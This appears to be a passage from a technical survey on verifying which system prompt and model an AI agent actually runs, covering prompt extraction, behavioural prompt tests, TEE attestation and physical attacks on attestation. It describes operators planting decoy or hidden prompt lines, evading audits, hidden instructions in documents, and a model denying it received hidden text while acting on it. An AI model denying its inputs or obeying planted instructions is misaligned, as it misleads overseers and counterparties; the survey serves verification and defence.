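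In a separate experiment with known prompts, Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and accuracy, and they treat consistency as a reliable stand-in for accuracy. The experiment supports this, but it cannot cover the two cases that worry a verifier most, where the model has no prompt or the operator has prepared a false one.

A model with web access can also look up a prompt instead of recalling one. When a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy had recited its instructions, Willison pointed out that the model might have run a search and returned the published prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. This helps an operator who has published a false prompt, because the agent may look up the published text and recite it.

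The operator can also plant an answer by adding a hidden line that tells the agent to recite the public prompt if anyone asks, which would produce a perfect match. Or the agent could be given the entire published prompt followed by a private paragraph and recite only the published part, so that its answer would be accurate but incomplete. Zheng and colleagues also mention ProxyPrompt, a defence that replaces a prompt with different wording that has the same effect, so even an exact recitation would not match the operator's original text.

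Models can deny having received text that affects their answers. 凤凰网 reported that the hacker who leaked the Fable 5.2 instructions put the sentence "I like turtles" into a hidden tag that the web app attaches to each message. Claude twice replied that it had received a blank message, but when asked to guess the hacker's favourite animal, it answered "turtle". This was one conversation, but it shows why a verifier should not treat a denial as evidence that there is no hidden text.

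Asking a model to recite its system prompt is least reliable for agents that use tools, which are the ones that most need checking. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) tested a standard extraction method on prompts at five levels of complexity. Accuracy fell steadily as the prompts became longer and more structured, and fell further when the service processed the output before returning it. Agents that use tools tend to have long, structured prompts, and their code usually processes the model's output.

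Comparing captures from different people helps rule out a prompt that the model made up. Lin and colleagues took 88 prompts from six public collections and checked whether the other collections had a prompt for the same product. They found one for 50 of the 88. The texts overlapped by more than 70% in 22 of those cases, including eight where they overlapped by at least 99%. Several collectors are unlikely to get the same long text from a model that is making it up. But they would all get the same text if it were a planted decoy, and one collection could have copied from another. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm whether any of the 88 is the exact version in use.

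A system prompt that an agent recites is more useful as a lead than as proof. If the agent recites a line that its operator did not publish, the verifier can test whether the agent behaves as though that line is in its prompt.

### Counting the input

An easier check uses the input token count instead of the model's answer. Providers usually bill by the token and report how many input tokens they processed, so a caller can compare that number with the length of the text it sent. *We Fed Claude Code's System Prompt to GPT*, by the presentation-software company Tosea.ai, describes a reseller that reported about 1,470 input tokens for questions of about 30 tokens, so something had added more than 1,400 tokens to every request.

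The input token count can reveal text added to the system prompt, but not a replacement of the same length. Only the API caller sees the count, so someone dealing with an agent would need the operator to pass it on. A dishonest reseller can also misreport it. In one investigation, an endpoint reported one output token for answers that the official API counted as four or five.

### A test where only the prompt varies

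A tester can use behaviour to determine whether two prompts differ without extracting either. Kröger and Barkett adapted Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues devised to detect copying of proprietary prompts. The tester must run the disclosed prompt on the same model and with the same settings as the agent, to serve as a reference.

1. The tester writes a set of questions and collects several answers to each from the agent and from the reference.
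2. An embedding model converts every answer into a list of numbers.
3. The tester averages the lists from each source and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages.
4. A permutation test, which shuffles the answers to each question between the two sources, shows whether the similarity is lower than chance would explain.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, using pairs of short prompts that were either identical or differed by an added religious or conspiratorial slant. They also tried it on Grok 4, using xAI's published prompt and a version they edited to favour a conservative Christian worldview. Accuracy ranged from 95% to 100%. Across all the experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 changed prompts and raised 5 false alarms on 196 unchanged ones. The test scored perfectly on Grok 4, but only against that one edit. The Grok result also doesn't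 show whether xAI's own service used the published prompt, since Kröger and Barkett supplied both versions.

The questions were related to the topic of the change but did not mention it. A worldview affects many answers, so general political questions exposed a prompt that made the model believe in a particular conspiracy theory, even when the prompt told the model not to reveal the belief. The Grok edit of May 2025 also surfaced in conversations about unrelated subjects.

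A narrow rule is much harder to find. For example, an agent's published prompt might tell it to split any joint payment evenly, while its real prompt adds a line telling it to keep the whole payment if the amount is above $10,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the tester asks yes-or-no questions, gets ten answers to each from the agent and ten from the reference, and compares how many were yes.

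A tester who asks random questions will almost certainly miss the line. If one everyday question in a thousand involves a payment that large, a set of 50 has about a 5% chance of including one. Otherwise, the two prompts lead to the same behaviour and there is nothing to detect. Even if the set does include one, the tester would probably not notice the difference. Suppose the reference agrees to an even split in nine of ten answers and the agent in only one of ten, a gap of eight. If the answers to the other 49 questions are evenly mixed, chance alone typically moves the gap between the two totals by about 16 in either direction, twice the difference the tester is looking for.

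A tester who asks directly about splitting $20,000 gets a clear result from 20 answers. There are 184,756 ways to divide those answers into two groups of ten, and only 101 of them give the reference nine or more of the ten yeses, so the p-value is about 0.0005. If the tester asks about five different amounts and tests each separately, the threshold for each should drop from 5% to 1% to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The p-value is still well below that threshold.

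An auditor who checks an agent on the public's behalf has to guess which topics a hidden line in the prompt might concern. A counterparty has an easier job because it knows what deal it is about to make and can test the agent on that deal. It should also test under its own name, in case the hidden line applies only to particular counterparties.

The test is more sensitive than a verifier would like. According to Kröger and Barkett, Levin and colleagues could detect typing errors in a prompt, so a significant result does not mean that the difference matters. Prompt length can also affect the result. Tosea's engineers asked GPT-5.5 for random numbers, colours and the like, and measured how far its answers moved on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). Adding 3,240 tokens of meaningless filler above the questions moved them by 0.355, compared with 0.066 for GPT-4o mini. An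 honest operator who publishes the core prompt but leaves out the tool descriptions could therefore fail the test. For the same reason, nobody can use Anthropic's published text alone to test whether the Claude app runs it.

### Comparing captures over time

Dated copies of a prompt can show when it changed. Willison keeps Anthropic's published prompts in a public repository, with a dated history for each model and a daily job that checks for changes. The history shows, for example, that Anthropic changed the Claude Haiku 4.5 prompt on 18 January 2026, three months after the model's release, while its name stayed the same. It also shows that Anthropic added a long section to the Fable 5.1 prompt against reproducing song lyrics, within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company over lyrics.

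Comparing incomplete texts can mislead, however, because a rule missing from the published prompt may still be in an unpublished part. The published Fable 5 prompt let the model end a conversation after one warning if a user became abusive, and the published Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentions this. When Willison asked Fable 5.1, it described detailed rules for ending conversations and placed them in one of the unpublished blocks. If the model was right, Anthropic had moved the rules rather than withdrawn them.

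By capturing system prompts, outsiders can track changes to text that companies never release. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared captured prompts for two versions of Fable. The older one prohibited bullet points in reports unless the user asked for them, while the newer one allows lists wherever they make complex material clearer. A tester can look for the effects of such changes in the agent's answers.

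Captures can differ even when the prompt hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues found two captures of Claude Opus 4.6, one of 102,000 characters and one of 237,000 that included full tool descriptions. They measure overlap as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length, so these two could score at most about 60% even if the longer contained all of the shorter. Their two captures of GPT-5 overlapped by only 26.1% because they were taken on different dates with different tools enabled. 凤凰网 reports that Fable's leaked prompt grew from 120,000 characters to over 950,000 in five months, but some of that growth may only reflect what each leak included.

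A verifier should take captures at regular intervals from the same account, with the same features enabled and by the same method, so that they are comparable. An operator can still avoid detection by changing the prompt between two captures, or for one customer only. The May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt caused harm within hours, so even daily captures might have missed it.

### Why a model audit cannot vouch for the prompt

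*API-TAIL* counts a default system prompt as a legitimate way of serving a model, so passing its audit does not confirm that a disclosed prompt is the one in use. Endpoints that inject their own prompts can still fail, though. One failed most of its audits, and another failed 0.4% of the audits with short answers and 52.5% of those with long ones. The second endpoint also used 4-bit weights and ignored the temperature setting, so the prompt may not have caused its failures.

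Audits that identify a model from its typical answers can mistake a change of prompt for a change of weights. When Tosea's engineers added Claude Code's 6,651-token prompt to GPT-5.5, its answers to their random-choice questions moved by 0.462, about the average distance between two different models on that scale. An auditor who didn't know about the prompt would have concluded that the endpoint was running another model.

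To check both the prompt and the model, a verifier has to hold one fixed while testing the other. A customer who has the weights can first confirm the model by re-running answers with the full input, then compare prompts on that model. A tester without the weights can build the reference from the same provider and model name as the agent, varying the temperature and other serving settings but keeping the disclosed prompt throughout. If the agent differs from the reference by more than those settings can explain, that would point to the prompt, unless the provider serves the tester and the agent's operator different models.

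### What the text is worth as evidence

Even a prompt that passes every check may reveal little about how an agent will act. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that regulators should not treat prompts as primary evidence of safety. The effect of an instruction depends on the model, the task, the wording and the length of the conversation. A person reads "be truthful" with a social understanding of the phrase, while a model responds according to patterns from its training. After the Grok and GPT-4o incidents of 2025, the companies changed the prompts, but both models needed further adjustments. A company could also comply with a rule about prompt wording while fine-tuning the model to behave differently.

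Neumann and colleagues nevertheless see value in publishing prompts. A versioned record can show when and why a developer changed its instructions and who approved the change, and it can expose gaps between public commitments and internal practice. A prompt is also evidence of its developer's intent. Lin and colleagues describe how a Shanghai court sentenced two developers to prison after finding that they had written and modified prompts to get around the ethical limits of an AI companion app. The court considered them responsible for what they had instructed the model to do.

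The two positions are compatible. Neumann and colleagues object to judging an agent by reading its prompt, but someone with the exact prompt and access to the same model can also run the agent through the intended deal a thousand times and count how often it keeps its word. This test does not require a theory of how the model interprets "cooperate". The result applies to the agent only if the tested prompt is the one the agent uses, so a small undisclosed addition is more damaging here than a vague or badly worded instruction.

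## Attesting a model inside trusted hardware

A hidden line in a prompt or a swapped model is hard to detect from outside because whoever runs the machine controls what information leaves it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes part of that control. The machine's owner can still start and stop the program inside, but cannot read or change its memory while it runs. Cai and colleagues describe this as moving trust from the provider's honesty to the hardware manufacturer's integrity.

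Current server chips isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version of this feature is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on attesting properties of generative models, makes the usual assumption that the adversary controls the host machine and its disks and also starts the virtual machine. A client therefore has to check how the virtual machine started before trusting it.

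### From published code to a measured launch

Attestation begins with the operator publishing the code of the program that serves the model before anything runs, so that anyone can compile it and hash the result. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same bytes. Cai and colleagues note that outsiders need this program to be open source, although the weights can stay secret. A dishonest operator could publish harmless code and run something else, so the chip has to record what loads.

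At launch, the chip hashes the virtual machine's initial memory before any of its software runs. That memory holds virtual firmware, which hashes the operating system's kernel before starting it, and each later stage hashes the next one. The results go into registers that software can extend but not overwrite. Extending a register replaces its value R with

R′ = H(R ‖ m)

where m is the hash of the new component, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. A program that loads late can add to the record, but it cannot remove itself or anything that came before it. If a cheat changes one line of the serving program or adds a startup option that leaves a login open, a register ends up with a different value.

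Files on disk need extra care because the machine reads many of them after launch. The language model developer Cohere offers an encrypted version of its hosting service, Model Vault, in which the operating system sits on a read-only disk covered by hashes, according to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*. The root hash is in the kernel's startup options, which the launch process measures. If somebody alters a file on that disk, the file no longer matches the root hash.

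A dishonest operator could also launch the right software on a vulnerable machine. Debug mode lets the host look inside the virtual machine, and old firmware may have known flaws. The signed evidence therefore includes the debug setting and firmware version numbers, so a client can refuse a machine because of either.

The measurement covers what the machine loaded, so it does not rule out later changes. An operator could launch the published image and then log in as an administrator to alter it, unless the image provides no such access. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the servers that handle AI requests from Apple's devices, rules out any privileged interface that would let Apple's staff bypass the privacy protections, even during an outage, and any loading of software at runtime to widen access. A flaw in the published program could still let someone in, and a correct measurement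 would not reveal it.

### Loading the weights

The serving program usually reads the weights from storage that the operator controls, so it has to hash them and refuse to answer if the result differs from the expected hash. The chip must measure the expected hash along with the program, or the operator could change the weights and the hash together. The program must also copy the weights into protected memory before hashing them. Otherwise, the operator could supply the right file during the check and a different one during loading. If the program rounds the weights to a lower precision after the check, readers can see that in its code.

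For an open-weight model, anyone can compute the expected hash from the developer's release. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One signature covers a list of hashes for all of a model's files, including its configuration and tokenizer, so a verifier can detect an altered tokenizer even if the weights are genuine.

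With this kind of check, Prime Intellect's servers would not have loaded the intruder's weights. If the intruder had also removed the check, the program's measurement would have changed, and any client that verified the measurement would have refused to connect.

### A fresh key and the chip's signature

Proof that the right software is running is of little use if the client's messages go elsewhere. The program in the TEE therefore generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It requests a report from the chip and supplies the hash of the public key and the client's nonce, which the chip places in a reserved field. The chip adds its measurements and signs the whole report.

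The nonce stops an operator from replaying a report saved when the machine ran honest software. Without the TEE's public key in the report, the operator could pass the client's nonce to an honest TEE, receive a genuine report, and forward it with the operator's own public key. The client would then encrypt its messages to the operator. With the TEE's key in the report, the operator can still relay messages but cannot read them or forge answers. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) distinguishes robust schemes, which put the connection's key material in the report, from weak ones, which include only a nonce.

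An operator could also try to forge the whole report, but it would need the chip's signing key. The chip vendor certifies that key, and the certificate chain ends at the vendor's root key, which the client already has.

The signing key also has to depend on the firmware version. On AMD's earlier chips it did not, so an attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and sign reports for any version. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* how SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent this. The chip repeatedly hashes a built-in secret, more times for older firmware, and derives the signing key from the result. Because the hash can't be reversed, an attacker who breaks old firmware can derive the keys for that version and earlier ones but not for the current one.

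### The GPU's own report

The CPU's report covers the virtual machine, but most of the model's computation runs on a GPU. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that protects data in the GPU's memory and encrypts its link to the CPU. An operator could attach a GPU with this mode switched off and read or alter the computation.

The GPU therefore produces a report of its own. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), this report contains a nonce, and the GPU signs the report with an attestation key that certificates link to NVIDIA. A valid report shows that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA product running in confidential mode. *PAL\*M* requires the virtual machine to obtain this evidence before it trusts the GPU.

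It matters that the measured program verifies the GPU, because a GPU report alone does not show which virtual machine is using the GPU. A client who checked the CPU and GPU reports separately could be looking at evidence from two different computers. If the CPU's report shows that the virtual machine runs a program that refuses to use an unverified GPU, the client has a reason to connect the two reports.

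### What the client checks

Cohere's customers run a proxy, a small program between their application and Cohere's servers. It makes the following checks in every session on AMD machines.

1. It sends a new nonce and fetches the deployment's public key together with the attestation evidence.
2. It checks the CPU's report against AMD's certificates and sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's online attestation service.
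3. It compares the measured software with a list of approved values, which Cohere calls a policy.
4. It confirms that the public key belongs to the attested TEE.
5. It confirms that the evidence contains its own nonce.

The proxy encrypts and sends the customer's request only if every check succeeds. On Intel machines, an Intel service examines the evidence and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes, and the proxy checks the token instead of the evidence. The customer then relies on Intel to examine the evidence properly, although the customer can ask for cryptographic proof that Intel's service ran unmodified code in its own TEEs.

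Cohere's web app also shows a green shield next to each protected model. Cohere warns that the shield is only informational, because nothing ties it to the customer's connection and a dishonest provider could show one next to any model. Cohere also offers a certificate for each response, which the customer's application can verify, so the evidence covers individual answers as well as the server.

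The policy deserves as much attention as the signatures, because a valid signature from the chip shows what is running, but the policy determines whether the client accepts it. Some of its rules involve judgement. On Intel machines, for example, Cohere treats firmware that is behind on security patches as a warning, which customers with sensitive work should review.

### Public logs of approved software

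Cohere writes the policy for its own service, which leaves room for another kind of cheating. An operator could approve a harmless build for auditors and a different one for a single customer, and both checks would succeed. A transparency log, a public list that its keeper can only add to, makes this much harder. The log hashes its entries in a tree, and anyone who saved an earlier root hash can ask for a short proof that the new tree still contains every old entry.

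For its AMD deployments, Cohere signs each policy release and records it in Rekor, a public log for software signatures. Each release lists the measurements of the approved workloads, which customers can compare with measurements they make themselves. Apple goes further by building the log into its devices, which it promises will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). Apple said it would publish the software image of every production build and record it in an "append-only and cryptographically tamper-proof transparency log".

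A log forces an operator to leave permanent public evidence of a harmful build, but does not stop its release. The evidence helps only if somebody examines the log entries. A counterparty with minutes to decide about an agent has to rely on other people having already examined them.

### What the hash of secret weights shows

Outsiders can't hash a closed model because they don't have its weights. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one set of weights. The measured program checks that the name always maps to the same hash, and as long as it does, clients can consider the model intact.

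If a client sees the same hash in March and in June, that is strong evidence that the same weights were loaded both times. Two customers can also compare hashes to tell whether they are getting the same model. The method also catches swaps too rare for a statistical audit to detect. A provider that sends one request in a thousand to a cheaper model would have to either publish code that does this or run a program whose measurement doesn't match the published code.

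The hash does not show which model is running, because a provider could have used a small model under a large one's name from the first day. It also does not show how the model behaves, because weights trained to break agreements have a hash as stable as any other. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, an attested hash helps bind a claim about the model but does not make the claim true.

Attestation makes tests more useful, though someone still has to run them. Suppose an evaluator connects to an attested endpoint, finds that the model kept 98 of 100 agreements, and publishes the result with the hash. A counterparty who later sees the same hash, with the same serving program and settings, can apply that result to the system it is using, even if neither party has seen the weights.

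Attestation also weakens a dishonest provider's best defence against statistical audits, which is to serve the genuine model only when it recognises an auditor. If the evaluator and the customer receive attestations of the same program and weights, the provider cannot route their requests differently unless the published code allows it. The model might still behave differently when it detects a test. The measured program could also compute facts about the secret weights, such as how many there are, and include them in the signed report. That would expose a small model sold under a large one's name.

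### What it costs

Cai and colleagues served the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on one H100 GPU with and without a TEE. With one request at a time, the TEE reduced throughput from 117 to 99 tokens per second and increased the wait for the first token from 65 to 71 milliseconds. With 64 requests at once, throughput fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second and the wait grew from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

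*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports newer figures for larger models. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, ran each workload on the same eight-GPU B200 server, with the protection on and off.

| Model and workload | GPUs | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, 1 request | 1 H100 | 15.38% | Cai and colleagues |
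| Llama-3 8B, 64 requests | 1 H100 | 2.88% | Cai and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, 64 requests, standard software | 1 B200 | 38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 32 requests, patched software | 1 B200 | 1.2% (median of ten prompt and answer lengths) | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 4 B200 | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 8 B200 | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
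| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), 32 requests, 256-token answers | 8 B200 | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), 16 requests, 32,768-token prompts | 8 B200 | none measurable | Asad and Grunseid |

Most of the slowdown in confidential mode comes from communication between the CPU and GPU. Each command the CPU sends takes about 12 microseconds longer because the two encrypt the channel between them. In one test with the serving program vLLM, the server sent about 185 commands per step, where each step generates one token for every answer in the batch. That adds about 2.2 milliseconds, close to the measured increase from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds per step. The added time stays roughly the same for larger batches, so a busy server loses a smaller share of its throughput. Bundling the commands removes most of the added time.

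The 38.9% loss had a related cause. The standard version of SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. A patch that moved the copying to the background almost eliminated the loss in a test with Qwen2.5-72B.

With several GPUs, the hardware also encrypts the traffic between them, which reduces the bandwidth of those links by 10 to 18%. GPUs that share one model exchange a lot of data while they read the prompt, so workloads with short answers slow down more. Using four GPUs instead of eight for MiniMax-M2.7 halved the performance loss while keeping 94% of the throughput.

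Individual runs varied by about two percentage points. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to start the virtual machine or perform attestation. Attestation normally happens once per connection, so the time it takes should matter little in a long conversation. For large models under ordinary load, trusted hardware adds much less overhead than most deterministic serving, and a provider can avoid the worst performance losses by configuring its software properly.

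### Attacks on attestation

In 2025, researchers published several attacks that need physical access to a server's memory. WireTap broke the protections of SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs, with equipment that cost about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Battering RAM extracted sensitive information from servers protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV, using a device that cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers led the team.

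*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) did the most damage to attestation itself. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose status was fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign SGX or TDX reports for unprotected software. They also presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, so a language-model application passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. Their equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

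The vendors replied that their products do not promise protection against this. Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain out of scope, as they were for WireTap and Battering RAM. It also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and it gives the same answer to a report from the KU Leuven-led group in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. The remaining advice is to keep servers on secure premises.

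A 2026 attack is harder to dismiss because it requires no physical access. Shen and Qin extracted the built-in root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version, which defeats the repeated hashing that ties keys to versions. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the machine's firmware, both of which the standard threat model for confidential computing already assumes.

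AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack starts from a vulnerability it had already disclosed. That earlier disclosure does not protect clients from forged reports. An update cannot replace a secret built into the chip, so reports from a compromised processor remain suspect even after the machine has a new owner. A cautious client should refuse reports from the Milan generation, which it can identify from AMD's certificates.

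### When the operator owns the machine

The physical attacks matter most when the party under suspicion owns the server. If an agent's operator rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud company, it may want to cheat but cannot open the server. The company's technicians can open it, but they gain nothing from the agent's deals. An operator that keeps the server in its own office has both the motive and the access. Sakurai points out that attestation proves what code is running but not where, so a client might receive the same report in both cases.

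Chuang and colleagues found this gap in practice. Many blockchain networks let anyone join from any location by presenting a valid attestation, so that users do not have to trust the operators. In BuilderNet, a system that helps assemble blocks for the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars a month, they showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without being detected. An attacker may not find it worthwhile to buy $1,000 of equipment and do some soldering to compromise an agent that negotiates small payments, but might do so for one that controls a company's funds.

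One response is to add evidence of where the machine is. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs a data centre reads each processor's unique identifier from evidence signed by the chip vendor and issues a certificate for it. A client checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the identifier in it matches the one in the certificate. An attacker who has extracted a signing key from a processor at home still fails, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to a processor the organisation never registered. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

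Other schemes differ mainly in whom the client has to trust. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. AMD can certify signing keys for individual cloud companies. *Mind the Gap*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, a blockchain research group, proposes combining the chip maker's root of trust with one from the data centre's operator. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote of the members and evidence such as a witnessed visit.

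These schemes all assume that the named organisation keeps attackers away from its machines. Sakurai leaves out organisations with poor physical security and processors compromised before delivery. The schemes are also much weaker against a company that serves its own models from its own data centres, since the certificate would come from the party the client wants to check. An outside register helps somewhat more if its members inspect the site and can notice later changes.

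### Who offers attested inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September survey of ways to govern AI models in use, examined the documentation of four large vendors. It found no TEE-backed inference at the API layer of Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock, and none documented by OpenAI or Anthropic. Ansari judged all twenty mechanisms in the survey ready only when the company running the model cooperates, and none adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

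Cohere's service, which is outside that group of four, shows that a model developer can already sell attested inference. The hardware is also available to others. Cohere's AMD deployments run on confidential virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Sakurai ran experiments on a TDX machine rented from Google.

The software may be a bigger obstacle than losing a few percent of throughput. Outsiders can interpret a measurement only if they know the program behind it, so a provider would have to publish serving code that it may regard as a competitive advantage. Every update changes the measurement, so the provider would have to log each new build before clients accepted it. A provider could instead show the code to an independent auditor who signs the approved hash, but clients would then have to trust the auditor.

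An agent's operator can rent a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, load an open-weight model and publish the hashes itself, without waiting for the large providers. Cai and colleagues built such an endpoint for Llama-3 8B, with a page where users could look up the measurement, the kernel, the startup options and the chip's signed report.

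## Attesting the prompt, and agents that call an outside model

An attested server can run the software its operator published and still give the model a prompt that nobody else has seen. The chip measures what loads at launch, but many agents read their prompt later, from a settings file or a database. The measured program treats the prompt as data, like a customer's question, so two machines with identical measurements can have opposite instructions.

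An operator can make the attestation cover the prompt by building the prompt into the measured software, or by having that software hash the prompt as it loads. An operator that wants to keep the prompt secret can instead publish a measured program that restricts what the agent does.

### Building the prompt into the measured image

If the prompt is one of the files the chip measures at launch, changing a single word changes the measurement, and a client expecting the old value refuses to connect. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a design of this kind for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The launch measurement covers the program that runs the model, the weights, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the security settings. When the agency adopts a policy, it signs a list of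 the approved hashes and enters it in a transparency log, so it cannot quietly change the list afterwards. The paper reports no experimental measurements of the design.

The agency keeps the rubric secret because applicants who knew it could tailor their applications to the model instead of improving their research. An auditor can still confirm that the machine loaded the approved rubric. A hash of secret instructions is less useful to an agent's counterparty. It shows that the instructions have not changed, but the counterparty needs the text to check whether they direct the model to keep its agreements.

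Every edit to a prompt built into the image requires a new build, a new log entry and a restart. The image also cannot contain text that varies between conversations, such as the date or the agent's notes on a customer. The design suits short instructions that should stay the same, such as a promise to cooperate.

### Hashing the prompt at run time

If the prompt changes often, measured code can hash it on loading and pass the hash to the chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE, explains that the program inside can add 64 bytes of its choice to the signed report, enough for two SHA-256 hashes. If the program needs to include more, it can list everything in a separate document, called a manifest, and put the manifest's hash in the report. An agent's manifest could contain the hash of its prompt, the name of its model, the TEE's public key and the client's nonce. The client receives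 the manifest with the report, checks that the manifest's hash matches the one in the report, and reads the contents.

The chip signs these 64 bytes without checking them, so the client has to know from the program's source code what they represent. A program could hash the published prompt and send the model a different one. As with the weights, the program has to hash the same copy it gives the model, and rehash whenever the prompt changes.

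Hashing every exchange gives stronger evidence than hashing once at startup. In Bicakci's design, the program hashes the model's complete input just before running the model and the output just afterwards. It then signs both hashes, along with the launch measurement, the hash of the application as submitted and a timestamp from an outside authority. An auditor can confirm that the approved model and rubric scored the file the applicant sent, and that nobody altered the scores later. Only an auditor allowed to see the secret rubric can recompute the input hash. The signed record does not show that the scores are fair or that the rubric is sound.

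### A private prompt behind a public wrapper

Many developers regard their prompts as trade secrets. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a developer keep the whole agent private while proving that a public guardrail ran on its answers. A guardrail is a safety check that inspects an agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs. The system is meant to expose developers who advertise a guardrail and then skip or alter it.

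1. The developer puts the guardrail in a public wrapper program and starts it in a TEE. The measurement m covers the whole wrapper, including a small Linux system, its software libraries and the startup script.
2. After the measurement, the wrapper loads the private agent with its system prompt. The agent can reach a language model only through a relay inside the wrapper, where the guardrail runs.
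3. For a user's message x, the agent produces a response r. The wrapper obtains a signed report containing m and Hash(x, r).
4. The user builds the public wrapper to find the expected m, checks the signature, and recomputes the hash from the message and the response.

Jin, Duan and colleagues built this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100, and the response in another 100, and the user's check caught every change. Their Telegram chatbot left the user's message out of the hash, so its report shows that the guardrail passed an answer but not which question the agent was answering. A report on a bare "yes" would therefore prove little.

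Generating responses and running the guardrails took 25 to 38% longer than without a TEE, although times varied widely between requests. The attestation took 98 milliseconds, which brought the average overhead to 34%, and the user's check took 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. That is 18.5 times the price of a typical machine without a TEE that can run OpenClaw (about $8 a month), mainly because the whole system has to fit in the TEE's memory. The extra cost is small for an agent that handles large sums.

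Jin, Duan and colleagues warn against treating the proof as evidence that an agent is safe. Guardrails make mistakes, and the one they used, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of unsafe messages in their test. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can keep testing against it until harmful answers pass. A flaw in the wrapper could also let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the check. They suggest limiting the private part to text that cannot execute, such as prompts.

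Anyone dealing with such an agent does not know its prompt but does know a rule that public code enforces. For some rules this is better than reading the prompt. For example, a wrapper that refuses to send less than an agreed payment works whether or not the model follows its instructions. But enforcing a rule such as "negotiate in good faith" would require another model to judge each message, and that model would make errors, as Llama Guard does. A wrapper could also check that the private prompt contains a published promise, but the rest of the prompt might cancel that promise.

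### The prompt is one segment of the input

Even a correctly attested prompt is only part of what the model reads. According to *AgenTEE* (2026), developers train models to give the system prompt priority over requests, earlier conversation and outside data, but the rest of the input can still change the answer.

An operator could hide instructions in any text that the attestation does not cover. For example, if an agent's program adds saved notes to each request, the operator could write a note telling the model that agreements with a certain firm do not count, and the hash of the system prompt would still match. To prevent this, the TEE has to measure the code that assembles the whole input, and the counterparty has to be able to see in that code what can enter the input and where it comes from. The operator cannot add private instructions if the code accepts only the published prompt,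 a fixed template and the counterparty's messages. If the code also adds memories or retrieved documents, the program has to report the hashes of those texts and the operator has to reveal the texts.

Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. Bicakci expects some applicants to hide instructions to the model in their documents, for example as white text on a white page. The agency's software therefore removes invisible content, hashes both the original and the cleaned version, and records anything suspicious. Bicakci acknowledges that this cleaning cannot catch every hidden instruction. So even an agent with a fully attested prompt and program might break an agreement because of a sentence on a supplier's web page.

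### Agents that call another company's model

When an agent's model runs on another company's server, a TEE around the agent's code can attest the request it sends. If the measured program checks the provider's certificate before sending, the operator cannot redirect the request to its own server. The program can also include hashes of the request and the reply in its signed report.

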